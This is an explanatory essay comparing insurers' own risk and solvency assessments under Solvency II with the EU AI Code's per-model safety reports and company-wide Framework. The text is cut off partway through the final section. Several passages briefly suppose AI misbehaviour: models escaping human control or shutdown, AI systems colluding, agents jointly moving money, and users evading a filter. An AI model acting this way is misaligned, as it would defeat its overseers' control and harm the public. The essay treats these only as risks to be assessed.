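# Whole-company and per-model risk assessment: insurers and frontier AI developers

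## Two kinds of risk self-assessment

European insurers and the developers of the most capable AI models must both assess the risks of their own business and give the result to a public authority. Such rules have applied to insurers since 2016 and to AI developers since August 2025. An insurer that sells motor, home, travel, liability and marine cover writes one assessment of the whole company, covering all five lines of business. A developer with five AI models may write a separate report for each, and the EU rules do not require it to write another that combines them.

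Solvency II, the EU's law on the capital, governance and reporting of insurers, requires every insurer to make an Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA). The document for frontier AI developers is the Safety and Security Model Report (Model Report). It comes from the Safety and Security chapter (the Code) of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies sign voluntarily.

### What an insurer holds capital for

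An insurer collects premiums now and pays claims later. It sets aside reserves, known in law as technical provisions, for the claims it expects. It also holds capital to absorb unexpected losses, for example if a storm season costs more than planned, its investments lose value, or a company that owes it money fails.

Solvency II's term for the cushion is own funds. The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), the EU body that coordinates national insurance supervisors, publishes the law article by article. EIOPA's *Own funds* divides them into basic and ancillary own funds. Ancillary own funds are sums an insurer could call in if needed, such as unpaid share capital. EIOPA's *Basic own funds* defines basic own funds as the excess of assets over liabilities, minus any of its own shares that the insurer holds, plus subordinated liabilities, which are debts repaid only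 after policyholders have been paid. If an insurer has assets of €1.2 billion and liabilities of €1 billion, including a €50 million subordinated loan, its basic own funds are €200 million plus €50 million, or €250 million.

The amount it needs depends on the Solvency Capital Requirement (SCR). Under the article that EIOPA's *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement* reproduces, the SCR equals the Value-at-Risk of basic own funds at a confidence level of 99.5% over one year. Value-at-Risk is the size of loss that a company will exceed only with some small, stated probability, so that here:

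P(basic own funds fall by more than the SCR within one year) = 0.5%

If the insurer in the example has an SCR of €150 million, it has a one in 200 chance of losing more than that in the coming year, and its own funds cover the requirement 1.67 times. If its own funds fall below the SCR, the national supervisor steps in and takes stricter measures as they approach a lower floor, the Minimum Capital Requirement. Most of the SCR calculation follows a standard formula set by law. With the supervisor's approval, an insurer may instead use an internal model, which in insurance means its own statistical model of its losses.

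The SCR covers all quantifiable risks, which by law must include at least underwriting risk in non-life, life and health insurance, market risk, credit risk and operational risk. It applies to existing business and the new business the insurer expects to write over the next 12 months. Reinsurance (insurance that insurers buy for themselves) lowers the SCR, but the insurer must then include the risk that the reinsurer fails to pay. Operational risk includes legal risk but not the risk of bad strategic decisions or damage to the company's reputation, either of which can ruin an insurer.

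Frezal (2017), in *Insurance Regulation*, treats the 99.5% level as a fallacy. He points out that Europe was just ending the Napoleonic Wars two hundred years ago, and that people have since invented the car, built apartment blocks and digitised financial decisions. Nobody has 200 comparable years of losses to count, so the one-in-200 figure comes from a model and its assumptions rather than an observed frequency. It can still serve as a common yardstick and as a trigger for supervisors, but an insurer that relied on it alone would be trusting assumptions that someone else may have chosen.

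### The three parts of an ORSA

The ORSA requires an insurer to look beyond that one number. Article 45 of Solvency II, as given in EIOPA's *Own risk and solvency assessment*, sets at least three requirements.

The insurer assesses its overall solvency needs, which are the capital and other means it judges necessary to cover its risks. It bases the assessment on its risk profile, its business strategy and the risk limits it has approved. It must consider both the short and the long term, whereas the SCR covers a single year, and it must include risks to which it "could be exposed" as well as those it already faces. The law does not prescribe a method, but the insurer must be able to demonstrate the methods it uses. Its processes need only be proportionate to the nature, scale and complexity of its business.

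The insurer also checks that it continuously meets its capital requirements and the rules on technical provisions. A company can meet the SCR on 31 December and miss it in March, which a year-end calculation would not reveal. Insurers that use adjustments allowed by law, for example to soften the effect of market swings on their balance sheets, must run this check both with and without those adjustments.

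Finally, the insurer assesses how far its risk profile departs from the assumptions behind the SCR. Suppose a small company insures houses, nearly all of them in one river valley. A standard formula that assumes a more typical spread of houses would understate the losses the company could suffer from a single flood, and the company would have to say by how much in its ORSA. An insurer with an internal model must do the same for that model's assumptions.

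The insurer must take the ORSA into account in its strategic decisions, repeat it regularly and without delay after any significant change in its risk profile, and inform its supervisor of the results. The ORSA does not set a new legal minimum. An insurer with an SCR of €150 million keeps that SCR even if it concludes that it needs €180 million, because the law allows the SCR to change only in a few specified ways, such as a supervisor's decision to add capital.

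The ORSA report is mainly a tool for the insurer's own board. The CRO Forum (2012), a group of chief risk officers from large insurers, described the board and senior management as the primary audience and the supervisor as a reader who needs assurance that the work is sound. Its sample report covers the risks that the SCR leaves out, such as strategic and reputational risk, and projects the insurer's capital over the period of its business plan, including under stress. The Forum also warned that reporting standards set from outside would turn the ORSA into a compliance exercise. Insurers had an obvious interest in saying this, but the law does leave them wide freedom over method. According to the European Commission, a directive amending parts of Solvency II, including group supervision, applies from 30 January 2027. It leaves the basic scheme in place.

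### AI models with systemic risk

For AI developers, the unit of risk assessment is the model. The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task and which other companies build into their own products. The language models behind chatbots are the most familiar example. The Act singles out some general-purpose models as models "with systemic risk", a term it uses for large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. In finance, the term refers to a threat to the whole financial system.

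The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the Code by a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, gives three essential characteristics of such a risk. It is specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, it has a significant impact on the EU market, and it can spread at scale through the companies and users that build on the model. Developers who sign the Code must always examine four such risks:

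- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- humans losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who take high-stakes decisions.

They must also look for others, among risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

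The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic calculations. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under these duties. When the Code was published, they warned that the threshold might soon stop being a good way to identify the most advanced models, since hundreds of models were estimated to exceed it within a few years, and they urged the Commission to update it. A company may therefore have several models above the threshold at once, some of them well behind the frontier.

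The Act imposes four duties for every model in the class, according to a summary by CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University: evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model and its infrastructure secure. The Code explains how to meet these duties, which the Act does not spell out.

### The Code's legal status and its signatories

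The code of practice appeared on 10 July 2025 in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing it is voluntary, but the duties in the Act bind developers whether or not they sign. The Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* describes the code as a way for developers to show compliance until European standards come into effect.

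Signing still affects how a company shows that it complies with the Act. The European Commission and the AI Board, which brings together the member states, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that enforcement for companies that adhere to the code will focus on whether they follow it. A company that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it meets the Act, for instance by comparing its measures with each of the code's, and can expect more requests for information and for access to its models. Signatories may withdraw at any time.

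The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign, and it is not listed. The safety chapter is relevant only to companies whose models fall in the systemic-risk class, so the number of signatories overstates the Code's reach. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are certainly among those companies, because the drafting chairs used models from all three as their examples.

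The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained its powers to enforce them only on 2 August 2026. These powers include requests for information, access to models and recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, made its first formal requests in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some of the requests concerned safety and security, outside evaluations of models, and monitoring after release. The Commission has not publicly named the companies that received them.

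### One Framework for the company, a report for each model

Signatories of the Code write two main documents. The Safety and Security Framework (Framework) applies to the developer as a whole. It describes how the developer assesses and reduces systemic risk across the models it is developing, selling or using. It states when the developer runs extra tests, what level of risk it will accept, when it expects its models to reach a higher risk tier, and who is responsible for what. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities that the Framework must allocate: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The developer reviews the Framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if it has reason to think the Framework no longer works.

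The Framework resembles an insurer's ORSA in that it covers the whole company, and its yearly review must consider how the developer expects to develop, sell and use its models over the following 12 months. But the Framework sets out procedures and criteria, while an ORSA contains a judgement of how much risk the company carries and whether it has the means to bear it. The Code does not call for a comparable figure or finding for the developer's models taken together.

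Before it places a model on the market, the developer must produce a Model Report that explains in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, what safety margin it has allowed, and under what foreseeable conditions this justification would fail. The report also includes the developer's test results, its estimates of the probability and severity of harm, its safeguards, and any reports from outside evaluators. The developer must update the report when something materially undermines the justification, and normally every six months for its most capable models. It may cover several models in one report if its assessment of one makes no sense without the others, and it has lighter duties for a model that it judges to be similarly safe to, or safer than, one it has already assessed. Under the Code's definition, one model can include many versions.

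The AI Office receives both documents unredacted, except for anything that national security law requires a developer to remove from a Model Report. Developers publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. CSET criticised this limit because it leaves outsiders little to examine.

The two self-assessments also cover harm to different parties. An ORSA measures losses to the insurer itself, and so whether it can pay its policyholders, while a Model Report estimates harm to the public. If a model helped criminals shut down a power grid, the damage would belong in the Model Report even if the developer lost no money. This difference becomes important once a company has to set a limit on its total risk.

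For an insurer or an AI developer, assessing the whole company takes five steps:

1. The company decides what the assessment covers: legal entities and lines of business for an insurer, models and their versions for a developer.
2. It counts the activities that customers never see, such as a developer's use of its own models to write code, run experiments and monitor other models.
3. It adds the risks up, allowing for those that tend to strike together.
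4. It sets a limit on the total and settles what it will do as the total approaches that limit.
5. The board, a supervisor or an outside reviewer judges whether the result is sound.

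## Deciding what an insurer's assessment covers

An insurer starts its ORSA with the whole company and leaves out only what it judges immaterial. The hard part is finding risks nobody has listed, perhaps because they come from a plan the company hasn't carried out yet or from a subsidiary that sells no insurance.

### The single company

Article 45 of Solvency II requires an insurer's ORSA to cover future risks. Under Article 262 of the regulation that supplements Solvency II, the insurer must consider how its strategy or the economic and financial environment might change its risks, over whatever period its long-term risks require. It must also consider whether its own funds and other resources are of the right kind to cover those risks.

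In its *Final Report on Public Consultation No. 14/017* (2015), which sets out and explains the ORSA guidelines, EIOPA asks insurers to cover every material risk, whether or not they can quantify it. These include strategic risk, reputational risk and liquidity risk, the danger that a solvent insurer cannot raise cash in time. A life insurer may own long-term bonds and office buildings worth far more than its debts and still run short if thousands of customers cash in their policies in the same month. The ORSA should also cover emerging risks, such as claims over a new material that may turn out to be toxic, even though there is no history of losses from which to estimate them.

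An insurer does not have to hold capital against every risk its assessment covers. It can arrange a credit line against a cash shortage, or stop selling a product that might damage its reputation. It must then explain which measure it chose for each risk and why. If it plans to act only once trouble starts, for example by selling a subsidiary, it must consider whether the plan would work in a crisis, when other companies may be selling too.

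The scope of the assessment depends largely on what counts as "material", and EIOPA has not set a threshold. During the 2014 consultation, some insurers and their associations, worried about the burden on small companies, wanted the guidelines to tie materiality to the standard formula or to the insurer's internal model. EIOPA agreed that a small insurer with simple risks should not need a more complex calculation for its ORSA than for its SCR, but it would not make the SCR a general cut-off for materiality. That seems right, since one purpose of the ORSA is to find risks that the SCR misses.

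EIOPA says an insurer's assessment should draw on every part of the company and cover all assets and liabilities, including arrangements that are not on the balance sheet, such as a guarantee given to another company. The insurer should also examine its own governance, because weak controls are themselves a source of risk. It should project its capital needs over at least its business planning period and consider outside changes in law, taxation, technology and the insurance market.

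EIOPA expects an ORSA at least once a year. It also expects a new one straight away after a significant change, such as a new line of business, a major change to reinsurance, or the transfer of a portfolio of policies. An insurer that starts selling cyber insurance in March, for example, cannot wait until its usual December assessment to cover the new business.

Article 306 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35* (2015) lists what the insurer must report to its supervisor about the assessment. The insurer gives its results and conclusions, its methods and its main assumptions. It compares its overall solvency needs with its regulatory capital requirements and its own funds. It must also describe how far the SCR calculation fails to reflect its quantifiable risks, with a figure where the gap is significant. This description shows the supervisor where the insurer's assessment covers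 more than the SCR does.

### The group

Many insurers belong to groups, and a risk can arise in a company that no insurance supervisor examines on its own. Article 246(4) of Solvency II therefore requires the parent, whether an insurer or a holding company, to make the Article 45 assessment at group level as well. EIOPA asks the parent to cover the material risks from all entities in the group, whatever their business.

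| Type of company in the group | Must it make its own ORSA under Solvency II? | How the group ORSA treats it |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer or reinsurer in the EU | Yes | Covers its material risks, even if it insures only its own group |
| Insurer outside the EU | No | Covers its material risks in the same way as those of EU business |
| Regulated company in another industry, such as a bank | No | Covers its material risks; it counts towards group solvency in proportion to the share held |
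| Unregulated company, such as a holding or service company | No | Covers its risks if it falls within group supervision |

Insurers outside the EU can be hard to assess, because local law or distance may delay the information the parent needs. EIOPA expects the parent to take account of this. Unregulated companies vary more, since a holding company may only own shares or may set the strategy for every insurer in the group. EIOPA therefore wants the depth of the assessment to depend on the company's nature, size, complexity and role.

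The last row of the table depends on which companies fall within group supervision. Milliman's *EIOPA consultations and the Solvency II review* (2024) lists an EIOPA consultation, held from October 2024 to January 2025, on companies that are under dominant or significant influence or are managed as one. A company that a group controls in practice but does not own outright could otherwise remain outside group supervision.

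Some risks appear only when the parent looks at the group as a whole. One is contagion, the spread of trouble from one member to another. For example, customers might abandon a healthy insurer because a bank with the same brand has failed. Other risks come from dealings between members, including loans, reinsurance, shareholdings and outsourcing. If an insurer in one country passes €40 million of storm risk to a sister company in another, the first insurer can properly report less storm risk in its own ORSA, but the group still carries the €40 million.

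Concentrations of risk can also go unnoticed. If three subsidiaries each hold €30 million of bonds from one bank, each may regard its holding as modest, and only the group ORSA would show that €90 million is at risk if the bank fails. EIOPA therefore warns that some risks may be larger at group level. The parent has to explain how its members' risks interact and whether any benefit it claims from spreading them is reasonable. The method of combining the risks comes later in the assessment.

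The assessment needs to examine a group's capital as closely as its risks. A group may have own funds of €300 million against capital needs of €200 million, yet be unable to use the surplus where it is needed. For example, a subsidiary outside the EU might hold €140 million and need only €20 million, but its local supervisor might not let the rest leave the country. Ignoring any benefit from spreading risks, the other companies would then have €160 million against needs of €180 million, a shortfall of €20 million. EIOPA asks groups to record how they assessed whether capital can move between members and absorb losses elsewhere in the group.

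A subsidiary must, in turn, consider in its own ORSA any group risk that could materially affect it. It can't rely on the parent's strength without assessing what would happen if the parent were in trouble.

### AIG in 2008

American International Group (AIG), a global insurance group based in the US, nearly collapsed in September 2008 because of activities that its insurance supervisors could not fully see or control. Its subsidiary AIG Financial Products sold credit default swaps, contracts in which the seller compensates the buyer if a bond or loan goes unpaid. Through these swaps, AIG had $79 billion of exposure to mortgage-related securities, according to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report, and it had not set aside capital to cover it.

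US law did not treat the swaps as insurance, so the state regulators of AIG's insurers did not supervise the unit that sold them. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal regulator of savings banks, oversaw the parent company, which had guaranteed the unit's obligations. As mortgage securities lost value and rating agencies downgraded AIG, the contracts required it to hand over more and more cash as collateral.

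AIG's securities lending caused a second drain on its cash. Its US life insurers lent bonds to banks and brokers and received cash as collateral, which they had to return whenever the borrower gave the bonds back. An AIG affiliate invested much of that cash in mortgage-backed securities. In September 2008 borrowers returned large numbers of bonds and asked for their cash back, but AIG could sell the mortgage securities only at heavy losses.

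On 16 September the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion. The government's commitment eventually exceeded $180 billion, according to the Commission. According to a list of payments AIG published in March 2009, by the end of 2008 it had used $22.4 billion of the emergency money as collateral for the swaps and $43.7 billion to repay securities borrowers. A separate vehicle financed mainly by the Federal Reserve paid buyers of the swaps another $27.1 billion.

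The swaps are the standard example of danger outside the regulated insurers, but the securities lending is just as useful for deciding what a group assessment should cover. The bonds belonged to regulated life insurers. Someone who examined one of those insurers alone could have seen bonds lent against cash, which is common and fairly safe, and missed that the cash was invested in the same mortgage market the swaps depended on. Only an assessment of the whole group would show that the lending and the swaps shared this risk.

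The ORSA rules did not apply to AIG, a US company that got into trouble years before they took effect. Today's EU rules would bring both activities within a group ORSA, but that alone would not have been enough, because the Commission also found that AIG's senior managers did not understand the terms and risks of the swaps. A group's assessment can cover a subsidiary and still be badly wrong if the people making it do not know what the subsidiary has promised.

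### One document for several companies

A group with ten European insurers would normally produce a group ORSA and ten individual ones. Solvency II lets the parent combine them if the group supervisor agrees. EIOPA's *Guidelines on own risk and solvency assessment* call the result a single ORSA document, which covers the group and some or all of its subsidiaries on the same date and for the same period. Subsidiaries not covered by the document still report separately, and their reports refer to the group ORSA.

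A combined document needs approval because it might hide one company's weakness. Suppose one small subsidiary in the group has barely enough capital while the other nine are strong. The group's total capital looks comfortable, but the other nine need not pay the small company's policyholders. With only a combined document, that company's national supervisor would lose the separate report that reveals the problem.

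The parent must therefore show the group supervisor how each company can still be distinguished in the assessment. Its application lists the subsidiaries included, gives the reasons for choosing them, and explains how each subsidiary's board takes part in the assessment and approves the outcome. It also describes how the group supervisor can extract the part on each subsidiary for the other supervisors. EIOPA added detail on these points after insurers asked for clearer criteria in the 2014 consultation.

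Before deciding, the group supervisor consults the college of supervisors, where the national authorities responsible for the group's companies meet. If the group supervisor agrees, the parent sends the finished document to all the authorities concerned at the same time, and any of them can request a translation of the part on the company it supervises. The arrangement can save duplicated work, but each subsidiary must still meet Article 45, so the parent cannot replace the separate judgements with a group average.

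### Changes from January 2027

The revised Solvency II rules widen what many insurers must assess and reduce the work for small ones. EU countries have until 29 January 2027, the day before the changes apply, to write Directive (EU) 2025/2 into national law, according to William Fry's *Solvency II Reform* (2026). The Irish law firm says the changes put more emphasis on the stability of the whole financial system, including by requiring most insurers to maintain a liquidity risk management plan.

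Insurers will have to analyse in the ORSA how the economy and financial markets might develop. Some will also have to look beyond their own possible losses and consider macroprudential concerns, meaning threats to the financial system as a whole, including whether their own activities could contribute to them. For example, if many large insurers sold the same bonds during a market fall, each might protect itself, but together they could drive the price down further. According to Milliman, EIOPA consulted on the criteria for choosing which insurers must do this extra analysis.

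The directive also explicitly adds climate change. An insurer that finds it has a material exposure must examine at least two long-term scenarios, one in which global warming stays below 2°C and one in which it goes well beyond that. The industry resisted an earlier step in this direction. In *Insurers raise concerns about aspects of EIOPA's climate change ORSA guidance* (2022), Insurance Europe, the federation of national insurance associations, objected that supervisors might turn EIOPA's guidance into a standard and require insurers to justify any departure from it. It argued that this would contradict the idea of the ORSA as a company's own analysis.

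The objection has some force, because an insurer that follows a prescribed list may not look beyond it. But a company free to choose its own scenarios can leave out the one it least wants to examine. Warming may also develop over decades, while a business plan covers only a few years. The directive sets a minimum and leaves the rest of the assessment to the insurer.

Small and non-complex insurers get lighter rules. According to Mondaq's *Insurance Quarterly Legal And Regulatory Update*, a company that meets set quantitative criteria qualifies automatically, and others with a simple business model can ask their supervisor for the same treatment. These insurers may carry out their ORSA every two years unless their risks change significantly in between, and they do not have to run the climate scenarios.

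EIOPA has also decided to shorten its own guidance, and in April 2026 it opened a consultation on 13 sets of guidelines, including the ORSA set (EIOPA 2026). The sets contain 294 guidelines. Hadjistyllis (2026), in *EIOPA Consultation on the Shortening of Solvency II Guidelines*, counts about 83 that EIOPA proposed to delete, including some on the ORSA. EIOPA's reasons were that the revised law already covered a point or that it had become normal practice for insurers and supervisors.

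In its response, *Public consultation on the proposal for shortening EIOPA Guidelines under Solvency II* (2026), the Actuarial Association of Europe disputed the second reason. It argued that a practice may be well established precisely because a guideline exists, and that the practice could fade as supervisors' staff change. It did not comment on the ORSA guidelines in particular. Insurance Europe, in a response with the same title (2026), wanted the shorter text to remain clear about the ORSA's role in strategic decisions. It also pointed out that deleting a guideline saves insurers little if the legal duty behind it stays in force.

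EIOPA's final decision on individual ORSA guidelines is less clear than its proposal. The consultation closed on 8 July 2026. A week later EIOPA (2026) published the last texts that the Solvency II review required, including revised guidelines on group solvency but not the ORSA guidelines. Chaves Anjos (2026), in *Da simplificação à governação da capacidade*, reports that by late September EIOPA had revised 25 sets of guidelines and cut their length by about a third, but this total does not show which ORSA guidelines EIOPA kept. The law firm Dillon Eustace (2026), in its *Insurance Quarterly Legal and Regulatory Update*, says that the shortened guidelines take effect on 30 January 2027 and that EIOPA does not mean to lower what supervisors expect.

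Deleting guidelines cannot remove a subsidiary from the group ORSA, because the directive itself requires the group assessment. It could remove some of the explanation of how to carry out that assessment. This may make little difference to a large group with experienced risk staff, but it might matter to a newly formed one.

### How a boundary goes wrong

Suppose an insurer's strategy paper sets a target of €60 million a year in cyber insurance premiums within three years, but the projections in its ORSA cover only motor and home insurance. This can happen when the strategy and risk teams each do careful work without reading the other's document. A supervisor who compares the two will notice that planned premiums rise steeply while projected capital needs barely move. EIOPA expects an insurer to consider a major decision through the ORSA before taking it, so the insurer should at least have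 estimated how the cyber business would change its last assessment.

The supervisor can ask for the insurer's record of its own risk and solvency assessment (ORSA), which should be detailed enough for a qualified outsider to evaluate. The record includes the assumptions and the board's challenges to the work. If no director asked about cyber claims, the insurer needs to improve the board's review as well as correct the calculations.

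A subsidiary missing from the assessment may be harder to spot. An unregulated company outside the EU might handle claims for five of a group's insurers but have few assets and small profits. A parent that selects companies by balance-sheet size would leave it out of the group ORSA, even though a failure of its computer systems might leave all five insurers unable to pay claims. A national supervisor might discover the dependence in one insurer's outsourcing arrangements and raise it in the college, where the authorities discuss the main findings of the ORSA. The authorities could then compare the companies that provide services within the group with those the parent has assessed.

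Comparing the ORSA total with the SCR would not reliably expose either omission. An insurer with an SCR of €150 million may put its overall solvency needs at €180 million because it wants a stronger credit rating, and still have left out cyber claims. EIOPA warns that the two amounts are not readily comparable, since the insurer may choose a different time horizon or confidence level for its own assessment.

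A reverse stress test can help find what the original list missed. The insurer assumes it has failed and works backwards to the events that could have caused the failure. In the group with the outsourced claims company, someone asking what could stop all five insurers from paying at once would have a good chance of identifying that company, however small its balance sheet.

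## Deciding what a model report covers

The Code applies mainly to one model at a time, so what a developer's report covers depends on what counts as a single model, which is often unclear. A developer may sell the same underlying model as a chatbot, a coding assistant and a cheaper, faster service, and change all three several times a year.

### What counts as one model

The Code's drafting chairs, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, define the word in a glossary. In the Code, "model" means a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. Its versions may differ in their fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), their tools or their safeguards. The word has a different scope in different contexts:

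- Where the developer is assessing or reducing risk, "model" generally means all the versions that "in aggregate" make up the risk.
- Where the developer is comparing models, it means one version.
- The longer term "AI model" also covers models that carry no systemic risk.

The Code therefore already requires developers to add up some risks across a model's versions. The assessment must cover at least the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and any versions in wide use. If one version can search the web and another can run code, a criminal might use the first to collect details of a software flaw and the second to test an attack on it. A developer that examines each version only on its own has not assessed the model as the glossary defines it. The Code lets the developer choose how to combine the versions in its assessment.

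Developers can easily overlook versions of a model with few users. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a report by the AI governance research centre GovAI, finds that evaluations of biological risk have focused on standard release to outside customers. Trusted-access programmes, which give approved users capabilities that the developer blocks for everyone else, have received less consistent attention. A version released this way may have only a few hundred users, but according to the glossary, the assessment covers it if it is the most advanced version with some safeguards removed.

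The Model Report must then describe the versions that the developer sells, uses or is about to release, and explain how their risks and safeguards differ.

### When a new version becomes a new model

The glossary groups versions under a model but does not define where one model ends and the next begins. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model's lifecycle as beginning with its large pre-training run, in which the developer builds the model's general abilities from a large amount of data. They count whatever the developer does to the model afterwards, before or after release, as part of the same lifecycle and not as the creation of a new model.

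The Commission took this broad view because developers often derive models from one another. They may merge the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of two models, store the weights less precisely so the model is cheaper to run, or train a small model on a larger one's answers (distillation).

The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, and the Code's recitals commit signatories to reading the Code in line with the AI Office's guidance. The law firm Orrick summarizes the guidelines in *EU Commission* (2025) and describes later development by the original developer as "never a new model".

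On this view, a developer that finishes a pre-training run in January, releases the model in June and sells an improved version under a new name in October has one model and one report to keep up to date. If it replaces that model in December with one from a new pre-training run, the replacement is a new model, even if the product name stays the same. Because the boundary depends on training history, a developer cannot split one model's risk among several reports by renaming its versions.

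The broad definition also affects deadlines. The European Commission applies the August 2027 deadline for older models to their whole lifecycle. A version released in 2026 from an old pre-training run therefore appears to fall under the later deadline, even if it is far more capable than the version customers had in 2025.

Distillation is the hardest case. The guidelines list it among the techniques that make models difficult to separate, which suggests that a distilled model can be part of its parent. But their annex allows the parent to be a different model from the one being trained. A developer counting the computation behind a distilled model need not include the computation used to train the parent.

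This difference can determine whether the small model appears in any report. Suppose a flagship took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. The developer then uses 4 × 10^24 operations to train a small model in a separate run, and another 1 × 10^24 to have the flagship write unpublished training examples for it. The developer must count both amounts, for a total of 5 × 10^24 operations, half the threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk. As a separate model, the small one would normally need no Model Report, unless the Commission designated it as carrying systemic risk. As part of the flagship, the same model, with the same abilities and customers, would belong in the flagship's report.

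Other companies that modify a model face a different test. A company becomes the provider of a new model if its modification takes more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If it can neither learn nor estimate that amount, and the original carries systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations. The European Commission reasons that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk, but accepts that few modifications may be that large today. A company whose modification falls below the threshold owes no Model Report, and only the original developer can anticipate the effects in a report.

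Computation is a crude measure of how much a modification changes a model, since modifications that use little of it can change the model's behaviour a lot. The JRC, the Commission's in-house research service, has studied how to measure the change in behaviour directly, which could help regulators decide when a modified model counts as new.

For now, much of what a model report covers depends on the developer's judgement. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, argues that the AI Office is enforcing rules whose key terms developers partly define for themselves. She wants a public taxonomy of the decisions behind developers' safety claims, such as when to stop testing, to make those decisions visible without dictating them. Where to draw the line between models would be a good candidate for this taxonomy. The Code requires a report to describe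 a model's versions and how the model differs from the developer's others, but does not require the developer to justify treating two products as one model or two.

### Provisions that look beyond one model

Several parts of the Code require or allow a developer to consider its other models. Commitment 7 lets it write a single Model Report for several models if readers could not understand one model's risk assessment and safeguards without reference to the others. For example, if the flagship checks every answer that a small model gives, one report can describe both. A joint report is optional and need not estimate the models' combined risk. Two models that make the same kind of attack easier do not qualify for a joint report if readers can understand each one's risk assessment and safeguards separately.

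The single ORSA document for insurance groups looks similar, but it is based on an assessment of the whole group, and the Code has no equivalent assessment.

Measure 7.1 requires each report to describe how the model has been and will be used, including in the development, oversight or evaluation of other models. The AI Office should therefore learn, for example, if a flagship wrote training examples for a small model and now grades its test answers. But Measure 7.1 requires only a description of this use. The developer does not have to assess what would happen if the flagship passed a flaw on to the small model and then missed that flaw when grading it. A careful developer would include this risk in its assessment of the flagship, but another could treat it as a risk of the small model instead.

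Measure 7.3 covers planned successors. The developer describes in general terms how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models. It also describes how future versions and more advanced models may differ in their abilities and tendencies, and what new safeguards it plans. This gives the AI Office early notice of a more capable successor, but the measure does not require the developer to estimate the successor's risk or the risk while the old and new models are both in use. Six months is also short compared with an insurer's business planning period.

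Under Measure 7.5, the report must include information that helps the AI Office understand whether the model changes the "systemic risk landscape" in ways that matter for assessing or reducing risk. The Code's examples are mostly technical discoveries. They include a new way to improve models by scaling them up, a much more efficient architecture, a technique that makes it easier to train a model across distant computers, and a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow. The drafters evidently thought this information urgent, because a developer that gets extra time to finish its Model Report must still supply it in an interim version. But none of the examples covers growth in the number of models a company has. A developer could report a new training technique in full without mentioning that it now has five models in wide use, up from two a year earlier.

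Appendix 1.3 lists possible sources of risk that the developer must consider when it identifies a model's risks. These include collusion, conflict and poor coordination with other AI systems, access to other AI models as tools, and interactions with other models in general. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal article on AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, connects these entries to the problems such systems raise. The entries bring other models into a model's assessment, but the developer must still attribute the risk to one model at a time. If two of its agents could together move money in a way that neither could alone, each agent's report might describe the other as part of the surroundings, and neither report would have to describe what the two can do together.

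A problem with one model can also require an update to the report on another. The developer must update a Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risk no longer holds, and one of the Code's examples is a serious incident involving a similar model. If customers find a way around a filter on the flagship that another model also uses, the developer may have to revise both reports. The rule links the reports after an incident or a near miss, but it does not require the developer to record beforehand which of its models depend on the same safeguard.

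The Framework assessment under Measure 1.3 has the widest scope. Each year, the developer checks whether its processes suit the risks from its models and whether it has followed those processes, noting any occasions when it did not. If it finds it may depart from the Framework in future, it must plan how to put this right. Because the assessment covers procedures, a company could pass without knowing the combined risk from its models.

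Even the Code's examples of reasons for an early Framework assessment refer to "at least one" model whose risk has changed or become unacceptable. They don't include a doubling in the number of models while each stays within its limits, though the list is open-ended and a developer could add that case. The Code doesn't require the developer to send the AI Office the assessment itself, so the AI Office would have to request the records behind it.

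### Whether "overall systemic risk" covers every model

Measure 4.1 is the closest the Code comes to a test of total risk. The developer sets criteria, usually tiers of capability, and uses them to decide whether each systemic risk and "the overall systemic risk" are acceptable. The glossary does not define "overall systemic risk". If it covers everything the company has released, developers must already do something close to a company-wide assessment, but not if it covers a single model.

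The European Commission's October 2026 report on responsibility for risk interprets Commitment 8 by considering the ordinary meaning of its words, the surrounding text and related law, and the commitment's purpose. It also applies proportionality and *effet utile*, the EU law principle that a provision should have practical effect. The same steps work for settling such questions about Measure 4.1.

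The wording gives some support to a portfolio reading, under which "overall" means all the company's models. Measure 4.1 refers elsewhere to risks "stemming from the model", but does not attach that phrase to "the overall systemic risk". The criteria also belong in the Framework, which covers the whole developer, and the glossary says they apply to risks from the developer's "models", in the plural.

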